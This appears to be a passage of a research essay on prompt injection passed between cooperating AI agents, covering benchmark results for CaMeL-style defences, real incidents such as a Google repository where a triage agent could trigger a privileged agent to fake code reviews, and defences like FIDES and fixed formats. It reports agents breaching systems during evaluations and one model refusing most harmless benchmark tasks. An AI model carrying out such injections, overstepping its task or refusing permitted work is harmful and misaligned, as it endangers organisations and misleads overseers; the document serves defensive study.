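To test the protocol, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. They kept the original 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, which cover office work, banking, Slack and travel, but divided the tools in each area among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. Pairing every task with every attack goal in the same area gives 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. Dividing the tools did not make the tasks noticeably harder, since the five models, run without protection, completed about 68% of them on average in both benchmarks.

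| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent stopped almost all the attacks that succeeded without it. The remaining success rates of 0.5% and 0.4% correspond to about nine attacks in total, all against the two older models that were also the most vulnerable without protection. All of these attacks used boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted feedback sent to two people about their websites. The orchestrator pasted a website's text into its request to the Slack agent, which then followed the website's instruction to send a malicious link to a third person.

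Nine cases are enough to show that boundary laundering can happen in ordinary tasks, but too few to estimate how often it does. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (95% confidence interval).

The low rates may be due more to weak attack texts than to the protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this as general robustness, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed. The 0.2% is probably also too low for motivated attackers, because an attacker who knew where one agent pastes text into a request to another could write the injection for the second agent, as in the applicant leak.

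### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. They used MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of 141 industrial maintenance tasks, from which they removed 29 that they judged impossible to complete as written. The table gives the share of tasks completed without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent and with multi-CaMeL, in that order.

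| Model | MultiAgentDojo | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% | 88.4%, 67.0%, 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% | 87.5%, 82.1%, 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% | 81.2%, 64.3%, 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% | 75.9%, 55.4%, 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% | 64.3%, 20.5%, 26.8% |

The paper describes the loss in performance as modest for the strongest models. That is fair for the step from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL, which lowers performance by 3.2 percentage points on average on AssetOpsBench. The loss from the whole arrangement is harder to call modest. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 each. GPT-5.5 also gained no measurable security in this test, because none of the attacks worked on it even without the protection. A company using it would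 have to justify the loss by the protection it might gain against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

The results for Claude Fable 5 are hard to interpret. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the remaining 45 tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

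The planning model commits to a program before it sees any data, which protects the system but also caused most of the failures. An unprotected agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can respond only if its program provided for the surprise. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the orchestrator's program continued as if it had received the data it requested. The manufacturer could have the same problem if it asked about one subsidiary of a supplier and the research firm returned figures for another.

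The planning model also needs the format of each result in advance to write a program that can process it. The researchers had to add these formats to all the tool descriptions. A company could do this once for its own tools, but a partner's reports would also have to follow a known format.

### A partner that does not run the protocol

In the tests, every agent ran the same software under one administrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not cover a partner that uses different software or misreports where its data came from. They leave peer-to-peer systems, in which agents have no common parent, to future work. Two companies connected through A2A are closer to a peer-to-peer system than to a hierarchy. The researchers do suggest, as a general principle, that information must not become more trusted just by passing from one agent to another.

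That principle works without the partner's help for a report that the manufacturer requested. The manufacturer can treat the research firm's agent as a tool with untrusted output, whatever system the firm runs. If the manufacturer's own agents use multi-CaMeL, text from the report can't enter any of their instructions, except through the interpreter's known flaw. But without tags from the firm, every value in the report is labeled with the same origin, "research firm", whether it came from a published price list or a hidden paragraph. A policy could still block account numbers from that origin and allow prices, but it couldn't distinguish a sound price from a planted one.

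Unprompted messages are harder to secure. Multi-CaMeL keeps tool output out of a message by checking the message in the sender's interpreter, which holds the record of where each value came from. The manufacturer sees only the finished text, so it can't repeat the check. If the research firm doesn't run the protocol, the safe course is for the manufacturer to treat the firm's whole message as data and handle incoming reports according to its own instructions. The firm's agent could then no longer give the purchasing agent a task in its own words.

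Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its history between calls may carry untrusted output from an earlier exchange into the context of a later one. Their tests avoided this problem by using a strict hierarchy, but it can arise in an A2A session, where both sides refer back to earlier messages.

False tags would be worse than missing ones if the manufacturer trusted them. Suppose the firm's software marks the attacker's account number as coming from a verified supplier database, and the manufacturer's policy accepts numbers with that mark. The policy would then approve the fraudulent payment. A signature would show that the firm sent the tag, but not that the tag is true.

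An honest firm that runs CaMeL is fairly unlikely to send such a tag. The interpreter attaches the tags, so a web page that misleads the quarantined model can't rewrite them. The flaw that Garby and colleagues found could still leave a value tagged as more trustworthy than it is. A dishonest firm, or an attacker who has broken into an honest firm's systems, can attach any tag.

The manufacturer can limit the damage by letting a partner's tags lower its trust in a value but never raise it. It can safely believe the tag "copied from an unknown website". If a value is tagged "verified", the manufacturer should trust that value no more than it trusts the research firm on that subject, which should be very little for bank details.

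## Has this happened in real systems?

Parts of it have. Researchers have shown that an outsider could make one of Google's public-facing agents start a more powerful one, and criminals have used a supplier's trusted connection to steal data from hundreds of companies. But none of the cases below contains the whole attack on the manufacturer, which would have six parts:

- text that an attacker has placed in material an agent reads for its work;
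- a first agent that follows the text;
- a hand-off that the receiver accepts because of who sent it;
- a second agent with powers that the first one lacks;
- a boundary between organisations, with one agent on each side;
- actual harm.

Many published cases lack the last part because they are vulnerability reports. A researcher shows that an attack would work, often on a private copy of the system, and the company then fixes the weakness.

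### A public agent that could start a privileged one

The most detailed account of a hand-off between agents is *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), which concerns the GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents. It describes two weaknesses that Lisichkin reported to Google in June 2026 on behalf of Pillar Security.

On GitHub, anyone can report a problem (an issue) or propose a code change (a pull request). Google's team had two agents do some of the resulting work. A triage agent read pull requests from the public and could label and comment on them. A Gemini agent did reviews and other jobs for the project's maintainers. It ran when a maintainer posted a comment that began by addressing it, and it took the rest of the comment as its instructions.

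The software that started the Gemini agent checked who had posted the comment. The triage agent posted through a user account called adk-bot, which had the status of a collaborator on the project, so its comments passed the check. An outsider could exploit this in four steps:

1. The outsider opens a pull request with an injected request in its description.
2. The triage agent reads the description and posts a comment addressed to the Gemini agent.
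3. The software sees a comment from a collaborator and starts the Gemini agent.
4. The Gemini agent carries out the outsider's text with its own permissions.

Another researcher had already made the triage agent post a chosen marker text in Google's real repository. Lisichkin tested the remaining steps in a replica, using one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. At first the triage agent ignored his request, because it had standing instructions to check pull requests against the project's contribution guidelines. It complied when he reworded the request as a routine part of that check.

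The Gemini agent had more power than its designers seem to have intended. They had connected it to a limited set of GitHub functions, but its settings did not restrict its command-line tool, so an attacker could run commands and copy the access token that GitHub issues for each run. With that token, the attacker could not change the project's code but could edit other people's comments, submit reviews and dismiss requests for review.

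Lisichkin built an attack that uses these permissions. The attacker first earns a reputation with genuine contributions, then submits a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code. Once a member of the team has asked a colleague to review it, the attacker opens a second pull request containing the injection, which hijacks the Gemini agent. The agent rewrites the team member's comment on the first pull request so that the comment appears to approve the code and ask for an automated check. It then posts a favourable review in the name of GitHub's bot, cancels the request for a human review and changes the label to "approved". A maintainer would see convincing but false evidence that the code had been reviewed.

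Google hardened the repository and credited the report but paid no reward. It replied that the project does not automatically merge pull requests after a bot's review, so a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, and that it does not reward reports that depend on deceiving a person. It also said that an attacker would have needed further deception to get past its other internal processes.

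Google is right that this attack could not change the code by itself. But it can mislead the maintainer, who decides based on a record that the attack falsifies. The employee who releases the manufacturer's payments is in a similar position, because the purchasing agent has prepared everything the employee sees.

### The same weakness in new automation

The weekend after Lisichkin found the triage weakness, the project added two more automated jobs. In one, an agent analysed issues as outsiders submitted them. In the other, an agent wrote a fix and opened a pull request, but only after a trusted person posted a particular command on the issue.

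The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot. An attacker could write an issue that made it post the command, which would start the fixing agent without any trusted person's involvement. The fixing agent would then read the issue, including whatever else the attacker had written there.

A filter limited the fixing agent to two command-line programs, one for version control and one for working with GitHub. The filter failed because the version-control program can start other programs, and because nothing checked the files the agent wrote. An attacker who got past it could read adk-bot's long-lived access token, an API key and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin made a video of the attack, from an injected issue to the theft of the token.

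Both jobs in this case used the same script, and the analysing agent already had the token and the cloud credentials in its environment. An attacker might therefore have been able to steal them without the hand-off to the fixing agent. This makes the triage attack better evidence that an attacker can exploit one agent's trusted status.

It's also unclear how much damage the stolen secrets could have done. Lisichkin could not see the token's permissions from outside and doesn't claim that it could be used to change the main code. Google considered the impact reduced because code is imported and reviewed internally before it reaches Google's own codebase. That review would not have protected the cloud key, which Google confirmed gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models. Google had removed the two jobs by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July.

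### Was the Google case the first?

Pillar's article calls it the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production environment. In *I'll just call you*, a poster abstract for the hacker conference DEF CON, Lisichkin claims only to have found "one of the first documented agent-to-agent paths" to a possible software supply-chain compromise.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a similar weakness in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. ServiceNow's agents can find one another and delegate tasks, and by default they belong to the same team. A user with few permissions could write an instruction into a ticket. When a colleague with more permissions asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent could recruit a more capable one, which would copy restricted data or change records with the colleague's permissions.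 ServiceNow said the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation.

The phrase "real production environment" also needs qualifying. Google's vulnerable agents were in production, but Lisichkin demonstrated the triage agent's hand-off in his replica. He gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts on the repository, but doesn't report that any caused damage.

Neither attack involved a partner's agent, since Google owned both agents in the triage attack and one ServiceNow customer owned both in AppOmni's. But the check that failed at Google is similar to the manufacturer's, because both accept a message based on the account that sent it. The manufacturer is in some ways worse off. Google could inspect the triage agent, see which texts it had read and remove its collaborator status, while the manufacturer can block the research firm's agent but can't inspect it.

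### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026, several news sites reported on agent attacks at well-known organisations, using a new name for them, protocol pivoting. The researcher Anas Mohiuddin Syed (Syed Anas Mohiuddin in the news coverage) reported the attacks. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines the attack as gaining access through one protocol, then exploiting the trust between protocols to reach capabilities that only a different protocol offers.

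*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) sets out four steps. It is a draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The instruction makes the agent use an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which treats the task as coming from a trusted source.
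4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

The third step is the same kind of hand-off as the one from the research firm to the manufacturer. But the attack in the draft moves from inside an organisation to an outside service, while the attack on the manufacturer comes in from a partner.

According to the news reports, Syed has shown this in practice. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez, names six organisations: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. In each case, it reports, an attacker could make an agent inside the organisation's network pass malicious instructions to other agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed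 the same MCP flaw*, gives a different list, which includes an Indonesian city but not Rapid7 or the US government.

NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the only official record among these sources, describes something narrower. This entry in the US government's vulnerability database covers the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. The flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly. The attacker or an injected prompt supplies a manipulated path, the contacted server responds with a redirect, and the toolbox follows the redirect without checking where it leads. It could lead to a service on the company's internal network.

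Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, which is serious, but the entry mentions only one server and no second agent. The flaw at Rapid7 scored 2.7. Google fixed its flaw by making the toolbox check addresses against lists of permitted and forbidden ranges, a conventional remedy for a kind of flaw that existed long before AI agents.

Syed's own draft also makes more cautious claims than the coverage. He reports trying his scanner for such flaws on purpose-built test servers and leaves tests on production systems to future work. The draft dates from June, so he may have tested production systems before October. Still, there is good evidence that several organisations had flawed MCP servers, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could have used those flaws to move from one agent to another.

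Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects to the new name because he considers protocol pivoting a type of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian site iXBT. The attack does start with prompt injection, as Syed says in the first step. The name may still be useful for what happens next, because an organisation that secures MCP and A2A separately could overlook the point where an agent takes text from one and sends it through the other. But the term "boundary laundering" already covers that problem, including cases that involve only one protocol.

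### Attacks with real victims

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, a popular coding agent. Cline's developers had used an AI agent to sort GitHub issues, much as Google had. The security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that text in an issue's title could make this agent run commands. An attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's release software also used to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions.

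Somebody apparently took that route and released a version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something much worse.

The Cline case shows that a few words from a stranger can hijack an agent and, through it, harm other organisations. However, the agent's influence spread through shared files and a software update, not through a message that a second agent read and trusted.

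The breach of Salesloft's Drift product in August 2025 is nearly the reverse. Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, and its customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

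Salesforce accepted the requests because they carried Drift's valid tokens, just as the manufacturer would accept a message signed with the research firm's stolen keys. The attackers didn't have to mislead a language model. The victims included Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, security companies whose own expertise didn't prevent harm through a supplier. Attackers might prefer a supplier to any one of its customers because, as in this case, it can give them access to many customers at once.

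A trusted tool can also turn malicious. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server researchers found in the wild. Its publisher released 15 clean versions, then added a single line of code that sent users' data elsewhere. An organisation that examined one of the clean versions before approving the tool would have found nothing wrong.

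These incidents belong to a broader change. Help Net Security notes that OWASP's 2025 report on agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition could cite known flaws, vendors' warnings or breaches for nearly every category. OWASP's review of the third quarter of 2026, as SC Media summarises it, highlights three sets of incidents:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and ran code on 41 of its production machines.
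- Self-spreading malware compromised hundreds of software packages.
- During another evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems.

The summary doesn't describe any of these cases as an injection that arrived through a partner's agent. In the Hugging Face and Mythos cases, the outside agents did the damage while pursuing tasks their own operators had set. The Mythos case still resembles the manufacturer's problem in that a security vendor was vulnerable because its own software processed what an outside agent had produced. The vendor's scanner automatically installed the agent's package and exposed credentials, which the agent then used to enter the vendor's systems.

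### Why a complete case could go unnoticed

The simplest explanation for the lack of a complete case may be that there are few targets, since Reid and colleagues found few companies linking their agents. Criminals also have easier methods, such as sending the accounts department a forged email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account.

That older fraud would also make the new one hard to recognise. Suppose the attack on the manufacturer succeeds, and some weeks later the supplier complains that it hasn't received payment. The manufacturer discovers the wrong account number, and its investigators would probably look for a forged email or a dishonest employee first. If they did trace the number to the market report, they would need the research firm's records to find out which page it came from, and a copy of that page as it was at the time. The research firm may not keep such records,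 and the attacker may have removed the passage by then.

Monitoring the purchasing agent might not help, because it would have done nothing forbidden. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a demonstration of this problem by Manifold Security. A contributor hid a comment in a pull request on Microsoft's platform for software teams. The reviewer's agent read the comment, started an automated job in another project, opened a page that the contributor had no right to see, and posted its contents where the contributor could read them. The agent had permission for every step, and Manifold wrote that the problem was "the sequence and intent, driven by text that a human never saw".

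Only one agent was involved, and Manifold had set it to act without asking for approval. With two agents, each side would see only half of the sequence.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks After PoC Exploits Atlassian's AI* describes another demonstration, from June 2025, in which Cato Networks submitted a support ticket containing an injection to a service desk. A support engineer used an AI tool to process the ticket, and the tool copied internal data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. The attacker never used the tool directly, so an organisation that logged only whose permissions the tool had used could easily blame the engineer.

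An organisation may also depend on whoever runs the other agent to tell it about an incident. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and notified more than 100 possibly affected organisations. It isn't clear how many of them already knew. A small market-research firm may lack the staff or records for such a review, and it could lose customers by admitting that its reports had carried an attacker's text.

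Outside tools pose a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports an Ox Security study in which 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so nobody else could verify what code they were running. Some companies don't know which AI systems their staff use. Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting unapproved ones.

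Legal reporting duties would cover only some cases. The EU's rules for financial firms require them to report a major incident within four hours, and its wider cybersecurity law requires an early warning within 24 hours. But the company must first recognise that it has had a serious security incident. One diverted invoice might not count as serious, and the company might report it to the police or its bank as ordinary payment fraud.

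A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that no complete attacks have happened. If *k* attacks have happened, and each has an independent chance *d* of being correctly identified in public, the chance that none becomes known is (1 − *d*)ᵏ. If *d* were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance would be 59% for five attacks and 12% for 20. At that rate, a lack of public cases would be unsurprising after a handful of attacks but unlikely after dozens.

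### The cases compared

| Case | Injected text | Hijacked first agent | Trusted hand-off | Second agent with more power | Boundary between organisations | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, triage agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a replica | Yes | No | None reported |
| Google, automated fixes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps unnecessary | Unclear | No | None reported |
| ServiceNow | Yes, from a user with few permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
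| Protocol pivoting | Reported | Reported | Reported, with little public detail | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| Azure DevOps | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| Atlassian | Yes | Yes | No | No | Outside attacker, no partner agent | None reported |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Through shared files | No | Yes, by software update | Unwanted software installed |
| Salesloft Drift | No | No | Through stolen tokens | No | Yes | Data stolen from over 700 organisations |

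## What can the receiving organisation do on its own?

The manufacturer can control how its own software handles whatever the research firm's agent sends, even though it can't choose which pages that agent reads or tell whether one of them has hijacked it. The safest rule is to treat everything from a partner's agent as untrusted data, including its reports, questions, status messages and agent card. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, applies the same rule to anything an agent retrieves, so that such content can't authorise a consequential action by itself. The manufacturer can still read the report and learn from it, but it no longer treats the research firm's name as a reason to act.

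Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a label that makes this rule exact. The label lists everyone who could have written part of a piece of data, and when software combines two pieces, the new label is the union of the old ones. If *W*(*x*) is the set of possible writers of *x*, a report *r* based on pages *p*₁ to *pₙ* has the label

*W*(*r*) = {research firm} ∪ *W*(*p*₁) ∪ … ∪ *W*(*pₙ*)

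A valid signature confirms only that the research firm belongs to this set. The manufacturer doesn't know which pages the firm's agent read, so it has to assume the set includes strangers.

### Why the Rule of Two has to count partners

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of three properties within a session: A (untrustworthy inputs), B (access to sensitive systems or private data) and C (the ability to change something or communicate with the outside world). A session is the work an agent does before it starts again with an empty context. The purchasing agent breaks this rule by reading web pages. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

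Suppose the manufacturer takes away the purchasing agent's web access and lets it read only reports from the approved research firm. Meta gives a similar example, an email assistant that avoids property A by reading only messages from trustworthy senders. The purchasing agent would then have B and C. The research firm's agent reads the web and sends reports, so it has A and C but no access to sensitive systems. Each agent passes its own count, although together they have all three properties:

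{A, C} ∪ {B, C} = {A, B, C}

The attacker's text enters through the research agent, which has property A, and exploits the purchasing agent's properties B and C. Counting the purchasing agent's properties misses this attack because a trustworthy sender can pass on text by an untrustworthy author. Another of Meta's examples suggests a better test, since its internal coding agent avoids property A by filtering data according to who wrote it. By that test, the purchasing agent has property A if any partner's agent does. The manufacturer then has to remove one of the three properties or supervise the agent.

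### Fixed formats in place of free text

A fixed format replaces the partner's prose with named fields, such as a price or a delivery date, each with a permitted type or range. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* tests this idea on conversations between a user's assistant and an outside company's agent. The software handles each incoming message in three steps:

1. A language model converts the message into fields. An injected instruction could mislead it, so the design doesn't rely on its judgement.
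2. An ordinary program deletes any field that is not on the list and any value of the wrong type or outside its range.
3. The program replaces names, which could contain any text, with codes such as "hotel_3". The assistant sees only the code.

A second component reduces the user's private data to what the task needs before the assistant sees it, for example by turning a home address into a region. The table shows the attack success rates in the travel part of the ConVerse benchmark, with GPT-5 in every role.

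| Protection | Unwanted action or choice | Private information disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| Data reduction only | 30.8% | 29.3% |
| Fixed format only | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Both | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% amounts to about two attacks, which is too few to show that the second component weakens the first. Across all three areas of the benchmark, the two components together cut unwanted actions and choices from 60.4% to 3.4%.

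A fixed format blocks relayed instructions because it has no field for them. It also blocks most of the questions a hijacked agent might ask in an open conversation. The manufacturer can handle agent cards the same way. Its software would take only the address and the public key from the card, and its own staff would write the description that the model reads.

About three-quarters of the remaining unwanted outcomes were sales of valid products the user didn't need, mostly in insurance. An insurance add-on is a legitimate entry in an insurance format, so the program doesn't delete it.

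The manufacturer could limit market reports to a supplier number, a product, a price, a delivery time and a date. The attack would then fail, because the report would have no field for the attacker's account number. But if the manufacturer also pays the firm to keep its supplier records up to date, the format will include a bank account field, and the attacker's number will fit in it. The program can verify the number's length and check digits, but both will be correct because the account is real. *Firewalls* acknowledges this gap and adds that conversion could even help a false value get through, because it removes wording that might have looked suspicious.

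The protection has few drawbacks in the areas tested. The rating of GPT-5's travel plans under these attacks rose from 7.71 to 8.27, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to deal with. Each message needs one extra call to a language model. The formats were large, with 112 to 217 fields, but a model derived them from example conversations. Travel and insurance are easier to reduce to fields than market research. Converting a market research report to fields would remove a paragraph on why a supplier seems to be losing its best engineers, which may be the most valuable part of the report.

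### Filters and rewording

If the manufacturer wants to keep the prose, it can extend its web filter to partners' reports. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker adapts to the filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences. Their automated search tries some attack texts, scores the results, has a language model vary the most successful texts, and repeats. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

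| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
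| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of attacks that used fixed texts, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. Combining several filters did not stop the adaptive attacks either.

The successful attack texts often looked like ordinary business messages. One presented the attacker's action as a company policy that applied to every rescheduled appointment. Another presented it as a required step before the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help. A filter strict enough to block such sentences would also block many genuine ones, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

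These rates are probably too high for the manufacturer's case. The automated attacker had plenty of computing power and saw the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who plants text on a web page sees neither the filter nor the purchasing agent, but one who can guess which commercial filter the manufacturer uses can get a copy and test injections on it. Human participants, who had less feedback than the automated attacker, still got 123 injections past the filters in the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the attacks that surveys have found on the web. Filters don't stop a false fact that comes without an instruction.

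Unit 42 proposes a related check for open conversations, called context grounding. The client's software records the purpose of the original request and compares each later message from the partner's agent with it. If the conversation drifts too far, the software ends the session. The check would probably have caught the share purchase in Unit 42's own demonstration, because buying shares has little to do with a request for news. It could more easily miss a question about a supplier's open invoices when the original request was for a report on that supplier, because the two are much closer in subject. Unit 42 gives no figures for how well the check works.

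The organisation can also have a model paraphrase the report before the purchasing agent reads it, in the hope that an injected instruction gets lost. The twelve defences did not include paraphrasing. Like summarising, it would probably garble a long instruction but keep a short account number, and the paraphrasing model can itself be hijacked. It also requires another model call and makes the genuine content somewhat less precise.

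### A reader without permissions

The manufacturer can also have one model read the report and another decide what to do, a separation CaMeL also uses. A report that hijacks the first model can't directly cause a payment, but it can make that model return a false answer. The amount of harm depends on what kind of answer the software accepts.

Costa and colleagues build such a limit into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. The deciding model sends the reader a question and specifies the form of the answer, and the software forces the reader's output into that form. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for a yes or no, three bits for one of eight delivery times, and about 33 bits for a ten-digit account number. FIDES records the type of each answer, so a company can let its agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted report but not on free text.

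In ordinary text, 33 bits is about four characters, which is far too short for an instruction but enough to identify any account the attacker chooses. Even a one-bit answer can be expensive if it is false and the question is whether a supplier is solvent. A reader without permissions therefore blocks relayed instructions as long as its answers are short, but it still lets false facts through.

FIDES hides data from the deciding model only when that data is less trustworthy or more confidential than what the model has already seen, so the agent loses fairly little capability. With all policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent on AgentDojo. The manufacturer's agent would lose more capability if the deciding model often had to weigh up a whole report, because the reader can answer only the questions it receives.

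### Policy checks outside the model

Like CaMeL, FIDES can check each action against a policy that the model can't change. In the simplest version, it labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Combining trusted data with untrusted data gives untrusted data, written T ⊔ U = U. The software carries out a consequential action only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Here ℓ₀ is the label of the model's decision to use the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the inputs. Suppose the purchasing agent drafts a payment using an amount from the contract archive and an account number from the report. Because the account number is untrusted, the combination is too, and the software blocks the payment. The report's wording cannot change this, because the check uses only the labels.

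The strict rule would also block a payment whose reference line quotes the report. FIDES therefore allows a separate rule for each input. The manufacturer could require a trusted payee and amount while accepting any text as the reference.

A second kind of rule limits where data may go. Each piece of data has a list of permitted readers, and the software blocks a message if its recipient is not on the list. This would stop the purchasing agent from telling the research firm which invoices are open. The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly, so an observer could still learn a little from which actions the agent takes.

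FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Without such policies, attacks succeeded against every agent design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Once a basic agent reads one untrusted item, the whole agent counts as untrusted, and the policy then blocks much of its work.

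All of this depends on correct labels. If someone at the manufacturer marks reports from approved partners as trusted, the policy will let the fraudulent payment through.

Someone also has to write the policies. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and colleagues (2026) try to learn them from an agent's earlier runs instead. Agent-Sentry records where each input to an action came from and compares the pattern with past legitimate and hijacked runs. If the pattern is ambiguous, it checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, are already known and come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

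Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of legitimate runs, but they built and tested the rules on the same runs, arguing that competing systems get equally complete information through their policies. The other results in the table, all from AgentDojo and the related AgentDyn benchmark, are less favourable. Progent is a system that enforces written policies.

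| System and test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, tested on the runs used to build its rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on runs held back for the purpose | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, with rules built from a different set of tasks | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The 79.1% figure is probably the best guide for a company whose agent starts working with a new partner, because the agent's past runs would not yet cover that work. At that rate, about one legitimate run in five would stop for no good reason.

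The manufacturer's case also shows a weakness that Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge. Their judge looks for values that come from commands or claims of authority inside otherwise descriptive text, so it can't reliably block a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place. A line in a market report looks just as ordinary. Agent-Sentry would not have protected the research firm either, because it doesn't cover attacks that only change what an agent writes.

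### Google's zero-trust design

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, combine several controls of this kind. They assume that an attacker can trick the model and put the limits elsewhere. In their example, a customer-service agent handles the return of a $149 order, and the attacker asks it for a $10,000 refund and for secret values from the server. The design has three layers:

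- The agent signs every change it makes to the database with its own key, which stays inside protected hardware. The database rejects changes without a valid signature.
- Any program that the agent writes runs in a sandbox with no network connection, little memory and a five-second time limit.
- A gateway applies fixed rules to incoming requests and to outgoing database commands, for example to stop a refund larger than the order.

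The signature would not protect the manufacturer, because the purchasing agent itself drafted the payment to the attacker and the signature would be valid. It would help investigators later, and it would reveal an attacker who changed the payee directly in the database. The sandbox blocks one way of stealing data, but only matters if the agent runs programs.

The gateway is the most relevant layer, and its value depends on its rules. In the published demonstration, the refund rule only checks that the amount "149.00" appears somewhere in the database command, so a command that mentioned this amount but also set a larger refund could pass. Saboo and Dong offer the code as a demonstration and report no attack success rates. A manufacturer that adopted the design would need a rule that compares the payee with the account on file, and would have to update such rules as its business changed.

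### Permissions for one task at a time

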